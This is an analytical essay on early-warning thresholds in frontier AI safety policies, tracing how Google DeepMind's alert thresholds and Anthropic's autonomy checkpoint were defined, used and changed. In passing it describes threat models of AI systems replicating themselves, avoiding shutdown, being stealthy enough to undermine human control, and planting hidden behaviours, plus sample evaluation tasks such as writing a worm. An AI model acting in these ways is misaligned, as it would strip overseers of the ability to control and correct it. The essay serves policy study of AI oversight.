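# Early-warning levels for AI autonomy and automated AI research, set below the levels that require safeguards

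## Why a warning level is set below the level that requires safeguards

Several AI developers have published policies that tie their safety measures to what their models can do. Such a policy sets a critical threshold, a level of capability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. Some policies also set a lower level, which models should reach first, as a sign that the critical threshold may be near. Google DeepMind calls its lower levels alert thresholds, and Anthropic for a time used one it called a checkpoint. Both are early-warning levels. The buffer is the difference in capability between an early-warning level and the critical threshold above it.

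The safeguards include security measures, which keep outsiders from stealing a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model). A thief could run the stolen weights without the developer's controls. The safeguards also include deployment measures, such as monitoring and restricted access, which limit what people can do with the model and what it can do unsupervised.

### Safety policies as if-then rules

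*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the form these policies share: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if it needs time to put them there. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer may release it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. People who disagree about how close such a model is can still accept the rule, because it requires little beyond testing until a model has the capability.

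Karnofsky is not a neutral observer, since he helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and is married to Anthropic's president. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalled that one aim was to put pressure on developers. He hoped that a company that had publicly called it unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain protections would work hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment.

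Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies by December 2025, nine of which use capability thresholds. Most of this began voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes their thresholds.

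Anthropic, which published its policy first, has since loosened the "then" half of the rule. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more demanding set of safeguards, which it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the AI policy institute preferred candour about constraints to promises that the company would not keep, but worried that other developers would treat the change as an excuse. The change also affects early warning, because a developer that has promised to do less at a threshold has less to prepare when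 warned that the threshold is near.

### Autonomy, replication and automated research

Autonomy is a model's ability to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools without a person directing each step. Developers worry most about two narrower abilities that depend on autonomy.

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to copy itself, obtain money or computing power, and keep running without human help. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) warns that if such a model got hold of its own weights, people might struggle to shut it down or to tell which other systems it could come to control. The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework adds that a model able to acquire its own resources could scale up harmful activity without the usual limits.

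AI research automation, which companies call "AI R&D" or "ML R&D", means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) estimated that the top teams at leading companies each had a few hundred researchers and engineers at most. A model that could do their work might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more, and AI could then progress far faster than it does now. Dangerous abilities in biology or hacking might arrive before anyone had prepared for them, and a lead of a few months might become decisive. Karnofsky called the gravest of these scenarios speculative and highly debatable, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind reason along similar lines. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that anyone with enough computing power and unrestricted access to a model that fully automates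 such research could soon reach capabilities well past the framework's other critical thresholds. A late warning about research automation is therefore worse than a late warning about most other capabilities, because it also leaves less time to respond to everything else.

One measure of autonomy is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers time skilled professionals on a large set of tasks, or estimate the time where they lack reliable measurements. They then run the model six times on each task and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Models typically finish tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour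 horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. It also does not mean that a model can replace any two hours of a professional's day, because the tasks are self-contained and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people timed on them lack the background knowledge of a regular employee.

### Why one level is not enough

Developers need a warning level below the critical threshold because they cannot measure a model's capability at every moment or put safeguards in place immediately.

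Developers train models in discrete sizes and test them at intervals, because serious testing is slow. A time-horizon measurement alone takes METR at least one to two weeks. Policies therefore set an assessment interval, the longest gap they allow between two full assessments. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which METR excerpts, called for a full assessment after a fourfold growth in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. The Korean company Naver planned quarterly evaluations, and earlier ones if performance had grown sixfold. Between assessments, even a finished model can become more capable when engineers find better prompts or connect it to better tools.

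The scores are uncertain as well. A test measures what a model did under one set of conditions, and the result depends on elicitation, which is testers' use of tools, prompts and repeated attempts to draw out the model's full ability. If testers put too little effort into this, they underestimate that ability. OpenAI's policy treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might later do. Tests can also overestimate ability, as when a model scores well because it has memorised similar problems. A single figure can also hide a lot of variation. METR put the time horizon of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

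Finally, safeguards take months or longer to put in place. Anthropic described its "ASL-3" protections in September 2023 and switched them on in May 2025. It did not spend all twenty months building them, but it said that several of its teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. Some protections may be impossible for any company acting alone. Anthropic cites a judgement by the research organisation RAND that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is not currently possible.

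Suppose a developer runs full assessments on 1 January and 1 July, and needs five months to build the required safeguards. In January its best model falls short of the critical threshold, so the policy requires no action. On 1 April a newer model passes the threshold, but the developer doesn't find out until the July assessment. It then starts work on the safeguards and finishes them on 1 December. By then it has held the model for eight months without the safeguards its own policy considers necessary. It could halt all work in July, but it would already have held the model for three months without safeguards, and the prospect of a five-month halt can tempt a company to reinterpret its rules.

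If the developer had also set a lower warning level and the January model had passed it, work on the safeguards would have started in January and ended on 1 June, cutting the exposed period from eight months to two. But a warning level can work as designed and still be too high. For the safeguards to be ready by April, the developer would have needed a level low enough for the previous July's model to pass.

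Testing before every release is not enough, because a model that can automate AI research can become dangerous well before its release. Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, but a thief can take the weights before then, and a model that automates AI research would do its most consequential work inside the company that built it.

### Three jobs for a lower level

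A warning level can trigger closer testing, start preparation for the higher level, or serve as an easier test that rules out the higher level if a model fails it. Policies often call all three uses "early warning" without distinguishing them, although they have different requirements.

Closer testing is the least demanding response to a warning. A developer runs quick, automated tests often, and brings in experts and slower methods when a model scores above a set threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude 3 in 2024. It found strict pass marks for biological misuse hard to define, so it set a low threshold and decided that a pass would lead to discussion with experts and an extensive review of transcripts. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed something similar. If a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further work or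 take other steps, such as running more precise tests. A false alarm at this stage only takes some staff time, so the level can be set very low.

Starting preparation costs far more, because it commits engineers and money to safeguards that no current model needs. Google DeepMind says its response plans exist to prepare for future models that reach the critical level. Preparation is the use of a warning level that matters in the timeline above, and it requires a level low enough to leave time for the work. Forecasts can also help a company prepare in time. In METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leading edge, staff periodically send the chief executive estimates of when a model will reach a level.

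A developer can rule out a critical ability by testing the model on an easier task that any model with that ability could also do. If the model cannot do the easier task, it lacks the critical ability, and the developer can carry on without running the hard, expensive test. METR requires that the easier task really be a prerequisite and that the model fail it robustly, even after elicitation as serious as a malicious actor with full access to the weights would attempt.

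A model that cannot manage two-hour programming tasks surely cannot run a month-long research project. Once it passes those tasks, the developer loses that evidence of safety without gaining evidence of danger, because the model may already be able to run such a project or may still be years away from it.

Anthropic reported reaching this position in biology and called it a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more. The results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Tests of autonomy have reached a similar limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update to its task collection, already contained relatively few tasks that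 the newest models could not do, and in May METR marked measurements above 16 hours on that collection as unreliable.

Harder tests can extend the period in which a model's failure is reassuring, but not indefinitely. Karnofsky proposes defining in advance the hardest evaluations that anyone could practically run within about a year, which he calls "limit evals". One example is having a model guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Such tests take a lot of time and money. Once a model does well on them, Karnofsky argues, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks the dangerous ability, and developers should act as though it may well have it.

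Preparing safeguards and ruling out dangerous capabilities call for different warning levels. A low level gives a developer more time to build safeguards. A test set close to the critical threshold can keep showing for longer that new models fall below that threshold, but it leaves little time to prepare once a model passes the test. A developer that uses one score for both purposes will serve at least one of them badly.

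### Late alarms and false alarms

Wherever a warning level is set, it can trigger too late or too early. It can easily trigger too late if the developer sets it according to how fast it expects progress to be. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR reviewed their own predictions about software engineering for 2026, made on 14 January that year. By February, the predictions already seemed much too conservative. One person's forecast is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but this forecaster knew the measurements well.

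Early alarms also have drawbacks. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) acknowledged that the security and deployment measures in Google DeepMind's framework may slow innovation and reduce access to useful capabilities. A company that accepts these drawbacks several times for dangers that do not appear has reason to take the next alarm less seriously, and so do its staff. Google DeepMind allows for this problem by letting itself move the alert threshold if a model reaches it but the company judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. Some provision of this kind is hard to avoid, because people will soon ignore a badly placed alarm that nobody may adjust. But the same provision would let a company explain away a correct alarm, and the people who decide whether the alarm was correct work for the company that would have to pay for the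 safeguards.

A developer can ease part of the conflict by matching its response to the strength of the evidence, so that an early, doubtful alarm leads to more testing and only a later, firmer one leads to expensive security work. Anthropic accepts in its current policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for research automation, tied to milder safeguards, may be sensible, but it has not committed to any. With graded responses, the developer must still decide how large the buffer should be, given the errors in its tests, the pace of progress and the months it takes to put safeguards in place. Even a well-placed level is useful only if someone acts when a model reaches it, so it also matters whether any warning so far has led a developer to do something it would not otherwise have done.

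## How Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work

Google DeepMind has set warning levels below its critical thresholds since it published the first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The current version is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported on 23 September that version 3.1 was still the newest edition on the company's list. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, follows that version's structure.

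### The two critical levels for AI research

Google DeepMind calls its critical thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. Version 3.1 has five, two of which concern AI research. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" once its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at a roughly comparable total cost.

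Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 for the first and level 4 for the second, on RAND's five-level scale. Level 3 may include measures that stop anyone from accessing the model weights alone. Level 4 may add further isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security. The company recommends only level 3 at the acceleration stage because it expects the speed-up to come from systems of models built into workflows, so a thief with one model's weights would get only part of the benefit. It accepts that level 4 may hinder innovation, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. Both levels are recommendations, and the company may proceed with weaker security if it judges that security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models.

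The acceleration level now describes an acceleration that has already happened. In version 1.0, the equivalent level covered a model that could speed up research significantly if a leading lab deployed it widely, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote "can or has been used" and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as its example. It dropped both the "can" and the number in version 3.0. The company can now confirm that a model has reached this level only after AI progress has sped up, so the alert threshold is the only marker in the scheme that can come before the acceleration.

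The automation level has also changed from requiring a model that could automate the whole AI research pipeline to the less clear "any team". The level is about the same as before if this means every team, but much lower if one team is enough, in which case the alert threshold should be lower too.

### From a new model to a response plan

Google DeepMind first decides how thoroughly to assess a model. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release, although the company may skip this for a release to a small group of trusted testers, provided it would accept the remaining risk even if the model had reached a CCL. Later versions built on the same foundational training run get a lighter check. After each round of post-training (the further training that turns a base model into a usable product), staff look at the version's origin, size, input and output types,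 and general benchmark scores. They may also run shorter versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

Staff then order another full assessment only if two conditions hold. The new version must have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and the company must believe that the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Version 3.0 formally required only the first condition, though staff could skip steps where an earlier assessment still held. The second condition saves work on improvements unrelated to severe harm, but it also allows a large jump in ability to go without a full assessment if the company already believes that the model is far from dangerous.

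A full assessment centres on "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around specific ways a model could cause severe harm. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power so that the results also reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. The company then compares its findings with the alert threshold for each CCL. This threshold was a pass mark on a set of tests in version 1.0, but in version 3.1 it may also draw on expert assessments and other sources of information.

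For AI research, those sources include the company's own experience of how much its models speed up its work. In other domains, testers must allow for outsiders who will try harder than they did to draw out a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it treats its own progress as good evidence. This is reasonable, since hundreds of engineers who use a model every day will find abilities that a short test misses. But such evidence arrives late, because a speed-up must begin before anyone can observe it. Outsiders also cannot check a company's impression of its own productivity the way they can check a published score against a published pass mark.

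When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the CCL and analyses the risk, with internal and external experts "as needed". It then draws up a response plan, which usually centres on applying safeguards.

Reaching an alert threshold does not itself restrict a model. Under Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk, a model that has reached none of the framework's capability levels is acceptable for further development and release, and an alert threshold is not one of those levels. A model can therefore reach an alert threshold and be released while staff are still writing the response plan. The company also says that it may wait until a model reaches a capability level to choose specific safeguards, since it cannot always anticipate what future models will need. That is realistic about security and monitoring, which change quickly, but it leaves unclear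 how much a response plan must settle in advance.

An alert also does not oblige Google DeepMind to tell anyone. The company aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL) and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. In 2024 it was exploring whether to notify relevant outside bodies earlier, when a model reached the warning level, but later versions of its safety framework contain no such rule.

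### How far below the critical level

The glossary of version 3.1 describes alert thresholds as set "marginally earlier than our CCLs". They are meant to prevent a model from reaching a CCL before the next full assessment, so the gap between an alert threshold and its CCL has to cover at least the progress a model could make in one assessment interval.

In Version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It would choose tests that it was confident a model would pass while it was still more than a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, away from the CCL.

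Suppose a model would reach a CCL at 600 units of effective compute. The alarm must then go off at 100 units or earlier. If a model trained with 80 units fails the tests, the company assesses it again at 480, six times as much. The model then passes and sets off the alarm while still below the CCL. Any model that fails has less than 100 units, so it will still be below 600 after a sixfold increase. If the tests are as reliable as the company hoped, and it keeps to its schedule, no model can cross the CCL between two assessments without first setting off the alarm.

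However, a buffer of one interval does not guarantee any time to prepare. A model at 99 units would fail the tests, and the next assessment would come at 594, so the alarm would go off with the CCL only about 1% away. A model at exactly 100 units would have triggered the alarm a full interval ahead. Preparation time therefore ranges from almost none to one whole interval, depending on where the developer's models fall. To be sure of having time to build safeguards, the developer needs a larger buffer.

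The later versions give no numerical interval between evaluations. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", and since version 3.0 the trigger for an evaluation has been a release or a material gain in ability. Without a stated interval, outsiders cannot work out how large a "marginal" buffer is, or whether it is large enough.

Since version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind has said that it may run the early warning evaluations more often, or adjust the alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate. For example, if models start to gain in three months what used to take six, a threshold that was six months below the CCL is only three months below it. The company can then restore the buffer by testing twice as often or by lowering the threshold. The rule is sensible, but it is optional, and the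 company hasn't stated what rate of progress would trigger it.

### What the later versions removed

The company's possible responses to an alarm have changed along with the timing of its assessments.

| Version | When a full assessment takes place | Responses to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Aim: every sixfold growth in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | If safeguards are not ready, put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as more precise tests |
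| 2.0, February 2025 | "Regularly", and for models that may be exceptionally more capable | The plan may include a hold if available safeguards are insufficient, or extra assessments if the model is quite distant from the CCL |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Before the first external release, and after a material gain in ability | No mention of a hold; extra assessments if the model is quite distant |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Before the first external release, and after a material gain that could undermine the earlier risk judgement | No mention of a hold; the company may move the alert threshold if the model is distant and the risk acceptable |

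Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it "would" consider a hold and in early 2025 that it "may" consider one, but by that autumn the text no longer mentioned a hold. The approval rules, however, became stricter. Version 2.0 required approval from a governance body only for the general public release of a model at a CCL. Version 3.1 also requires approval for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, of a model that has reached either an AI research CCL or the lower level for stealth described below. Reaching an alert threshold does not trigger this requirement, and further development does not need the same approval.

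Version 1.0 also had an autonomy domain, whose one CCL described autonomous replication on rented hardware. Google DeepMind removed this domain in version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025. It explained in a footnote that a new section on models that purposefully undermine human control covered most of the advanced risk. It also thought that RAND's security level 2 would be adequate for the risk of people misusing such a model, and that no heightened deployment safeguards would be necessary.

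The first level in the new section instead concerned situational awareness (the ability to work out and use details of the setting in which the model runs) and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight). These differ from the ability to replicate, since a model might be good at renting servers and copying itself but bad at hiding, or the reverse. Google DeepMind has had no CCL for replication itself since February 2025, and so no alert threshold for it.

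### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.0 included the stealth and awareness level only as an illustration, with no rules for accepting risk. Version 3.1 made it one of two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), a new kind of level for harm that is "significant but not severe". A model reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL when it is stealthy and situationally aware enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

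TCLs and alert thresholds both lie below CCLs. An alert threshold is defined by its distance from a CCL, and reaching one is a signal to prepare. A TCL instead marks a danger that the model may already pose, so reaching one brings its own requirements. For example, once a model reaches the stealth TCL, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the remaining risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), including from high-risk internal uses. If it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

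The stealth TCL is also a poor warning for the two AI research CCLs, because a model could become an excellent researcher without becoming stealthy. The company nonetheless places all three levels in one domain and describes the TCL as the lower tier. A member of GovAI who welcomes the new tier writes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the definition of this TCL is notably vague and that it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

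The change attached duties to the level, which had none in version 3.0. The level is still weaker than in version 2.0, which used nearly the same words for a CCL, a level of potentially severe harm. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds only for CCLs, so a model can approach the stealth TCL without reaching an alert threshold, although staff still test how close it is.

### Moving an alert threshold

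Version 3.1 added a second way to adjust an alert threshold. If a model reaches the threshold but the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the response plan may include updating the threshold "to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate". The only change log entry that this fits under is "more detail on our risk management process", which Rijo classes as editorial.

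A good argument for the rule is that the company must set an alert threshold before it has seen the model, by guessing how test results relate to a CCL. Experts who later examine the model know more. If they find it far from the CCL, the buffer was larger than intended, and raising the threshold corrects this, just as the company may lower the threshold when fast progress shrinks the buffer. If the company left the threshold alone, later models would probably all exceed it, and the alarm would not distinguish a model slightly above the threshold from one about to reach the CCL. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 allowed something similar in practice. If a model set off the alarm while still far from the CCL, the company could add assessments to flag when stronger safeguards were needed, in effect a second, higher alarm.

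But the new rule takes effect only after a model has passed a threshold. The expert review can then cancel a false alarm, or a true one if the experts are wrong. If the threshold is too high, there is no alarm, and so no review that might find the mistake. The rule about fast progress could correct a threshold that is too high, if someone invokes it.

Dismissing one alarm is also different from moving the threshold. A hospital that finds nothing after a suspicious scan sends the patient home, but it does not raise the cut-off for every later patient because of one case. If Google DeepMind only dismissed the alarm, the next model to reach the same threshold would get its own expert review. Once the company has raised the threshold, a stronger model can pass the old one without a review.

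Whether the rule amounts to recalibration or cancellation depends on who decides and on what evidence, because Google DeepMind does not define "distant", limit how far or how often it may move a threshold, or promise to publish the old and new values. Under version 2.0, appropriate governance bodies had to review and approve response plans, and the company named three internal councils as examples. Version 3.1's short governance passage names no bodies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that passage for leaving out who makes which decisions, who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree.

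Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that 90 specialists who assess the risks of Gemini, Google's main family of models, would move in September from DeepMind to Google's public policy and government relations unit. The move could give them some distance from the teams that build the models, but it could also bring them closer to people whose job is to present the company well.

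A company can most easily defend moving a threshold when its evidence that a model is still distant is independent of its general confidence in its models, and when it has fixed in advance what would trigger the next alert. Version 3.1 requires neither. The sixfold margin in version 1.0 was crude, but under it, calling a model distant would have meant that reaching the CCL would take more than six times the model's effective compute, and later models could have shown that claim to be wrong.

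## How Anthropic's autonomy checkpoint was defined, used and replaced

Google DeepMind has kept its alert thresholds since 2024 while loosening the rules around them. Anthropic changed the purpose of its lower level. In 2023 it set an autonomy test and said it would have to add safeguards if a model passed. It turned the test into a warning in October 2024 and removed it in February 2026.

### A test that triggered safeguards

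Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed its models of the time at ASL-2. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would need security that made criminals and other non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights and states unable to do so without significant expense. Before deploying one, it would also need outside experts to have tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from the model.

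A model could reach ASL-3 by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse or by showing early signs of autonomous replication. To test for replication, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each meant to take an expert 2 to 8 hours. Two were to set up a counterfeit of Anthropic's online service that collected users' access keys, and to write a worm, a self-spreading program, that used a language model to move between badly protected machines on a test network. The other three were to plant a hidden behaviour in an open model, break into a flawed server, and add an administrator's page to a common web framework.

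Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computation per attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's work. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected engineers could easily improve on a 10% success rate. A model reached the checkpoint if it passed at least half the tasks, which meant at least three of the five.

This was a low bar. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). A model with a 10% success rate on every task would pass each task 65% of the time, and would pass three or more of the five about 77% of the time. The rule could therefore flag models that failed nearly every attempt, but with so few tasks it would still miss a model exactly at the intended 10% about one time in four.

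The low bar helped create a buffer. Anthropic aimed for tests that would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, a margin of about half a year at the pace of progress it later estimated. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. The buffer was therefore larger than the interval between tests, whereas Google DeepMind's first framework made the two equal. If the dangerous level is at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should trigger at 100. A model at 99 units doesn't trigger them, and the next assessment comes at 396. The tests then trigger while the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level, and training can continue safely while staff finish the evaluations.

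If a model triggered the alarm before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the model. If the model was far from dangerous, meaning the buffer was larger than sixfold, Anthropic would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, staff would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. This procedure, like Google DeepMind's current rule for moving an alert threshold, let Anthropic correct a false alarm, but it had to pause training while it did so.

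Anthropic was unclear about whether the tests marked the critical threshold or a point below it. It defined an ASL-3 model by a 50% success rate on the tests, but elsewhere described them as warnings that would trigger before a model reached ASL-3. If passing them made a model ASL-3, there was no buffer below that level. Anthropic had also not separately described the real danger, if it lay a factor of six further on.

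### From trigger to checkpoint

Version 2.0, effective 15 October 2024, settled this question by making the level a warning. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), reaching the new checkpoint would prompt further evaluation and speed up preparation but no longer automatically require higher safeguards. A new threshold for AI research became the critical one.

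The checkpoint kept the old measure of difficulty. A model reached the checkpoint when it could autonomously perform a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks that would take an expert 2 to 8 hours and that could be precursors to full replication or automated AI research. Anthropic dropped the pass rule and gave no number for "a wide range", so an outsider could no longer tell from a test score whether a model had reached the checkpoint. Anthropic now preferred to use all the evidence to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and because it revised its best tests too often for the board to approve each change.

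Anthropic committed to aim to meet, or nearly meet, the ASL-3 security standard by the time it reached the checkpoint. At that point, it would also publish an update on its progress and begin testing for the full AI research threshold and any additional risks.

Anthropic planned to have nearly finished the security work by the time a model reached the checkpoint, rather than start it then, which is unusual for a warning level. A developer that meets such a deadline needs little further time before the critical threshold, so the size of the buffer between the two levels matters less. However, it must start work before the checkpoint is reached, based on a forecast of when its models will reach it. Anthropic promised only to "aim" for this goal and set no penalty for missing it.

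### Using the checkpoint to rule out automated research

The checkpoint also made testing easier. If a model had not reached it, Anthropic considered that enough to rule out the model having reached the AI research thresholds. Anthropic gave little argument for this beyond calling the checkpoint an earlier, less capable level, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Such a researcher regularly does software tasks that take several hours, so a model that cannot do a wide range of these tasks cannot do the job.

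Failing the checkpoint was weaker evidence that a model was below the other research threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic defined that threshold by how fast the field moved, without listing any skills a model would need. A model that was exceptional at one slow step in AI development, such as making training code run faster, could in principle reach the threshold without being good at the wide range of software tasks needed to pass the checkpoint. It would have had to remove a very large bottleneck to double the pace by itself, so this possibility probably mattered little in 2024.

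The shortcut also relied on testers who could draw out what a model could do. For its formal assessments, Anthropic required them to use models without safety training, because that training can make a model refuse tasks, and to allow for the tools and fine-tuning available to a realistic attacker. But in a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

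Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough from each threshold, and it promised to act as though the model had crossed any threshold for which it could not show this. Once a model passed the checkpoint, Anthropic could no longer use the shortcut and had to find other evidence or apply the stronger safeguards. This burden of proof gave the checkpoint more force than the three duties did.

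### Why Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer

Version 2.0 also removed the sixfold figure. Anthropic said that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced, and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions of the exact buffer needed. It still called such predictions an aspirational goal.

Anthropic had already failed to apply the sixfold buffer consistently. Its review of the first year found that the evaluations in one domain "were not explicitly designed" to establish that buffer. Staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic judged the current risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

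Confirming a sixfold buffer is technically difficult because a developer must know how much more training would take a model from passing the test tasks to being dangerous. The developer can estimate how test scores rise with effective compute by testing models of different sizes, but this method cannot show where danger begins because the developer has no dangerous model to measure.

Uncertainty about how large a buffer should be does not by itself justify having no figure, because a developer could choose a generous one and accept more false alarms. Under version 1.0, each false alarm could have stopped training, so a large buffer would have been disruptive. Under version 2.0, the checkpoint led only to more tests and faster preparation, so Anthropic gave up the number just when a large buffer had become less disruptive.

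Anthropic kept the fourfold testing interval but stated no buffer, so readers can tell how often it tests but not whether it would test in time. It also lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because under the shorter one teams had prioritized running evaluations frequently over improving them. The latest round had run three days late, and staff had used the delay to improve elicitation.

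Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal forecasts, asking its staff to estimate how much a model's results would improve through better elicitation and further training before the next full assessment. If a model fell just below a critical threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures were ready. This preserved some of the buffer's protection, but the officer decided whether to apply the limit.

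### Whether the change weakened a binding rule

Anthropic could be accused of downgrading a binding trigger to a checkpoint just as it was about to matter. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to halt training if a model passed half the tasks before the ASL-3 security measures were ready. GovAI likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not implement adequate protections before the next level. A year later, if a model could do tasks of the same length, the company had only to aim for better security, report on its progress and test further. In version 1.0, Anthropic had expected the ASL-3 requirements to be difficult constraints that might become relevant "in the next year or two", and it removed this constraint after thirteen months.

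Anthropic said the original trigger was a placeholder, meant to keep some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. It now believed that these capabilities, at the levels it had first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard".

The 2023 text supports this answer. In it, Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive in the real world or to overcome simple security measures meant to stop it from stealing its own weights. The company was more worried that someone would steal the model and use it to make weapons, and it saw only a small risk that later improvements would let a stolen model spread. The sample tasks were also only loosely related to replication. A model could have reached the checkpoint by adding the administrator's page, altering the open model and breaking into the flawed server, without copying itself. Requiring expensive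 security for every model that could do a day's programming might have done little to prevent uncontrolled replication.

But the changelog gives only the conclusion that ASL-3 was unnecessary, with no analysis of what a stolen model at this level could do. Anthropic could also have corrected a trigger that was too low by raising the binding threshold. Version 1.0 had sketched a higher threshold for ASL-4, which a model would meet if it could unambiguously replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world, although focused human effort could still stop it.

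Anthropic did not adopt that level. The critical thresholds in versions 2.1 and 2.2 cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and AI research, and mention replication only as something the checkpoint might foreshadow. Version 3.4 has no threshold for replication either. Anthropic had good reasons to stop requiring ASL-3 at a low level of autonomy, but they do not explain why no amount of replication ability now triggers safeguards on its own. Google DeepMind has had the same gap since it removed its autonomy domain in February 2025.

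### AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), effective 31 March, made the two ways of reaching the AI research threshold into separate thresholds with different safeguards.

A model reached the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to meet the ASL-3 security standard and write an "affirmative case". In this written argument, it would identify the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

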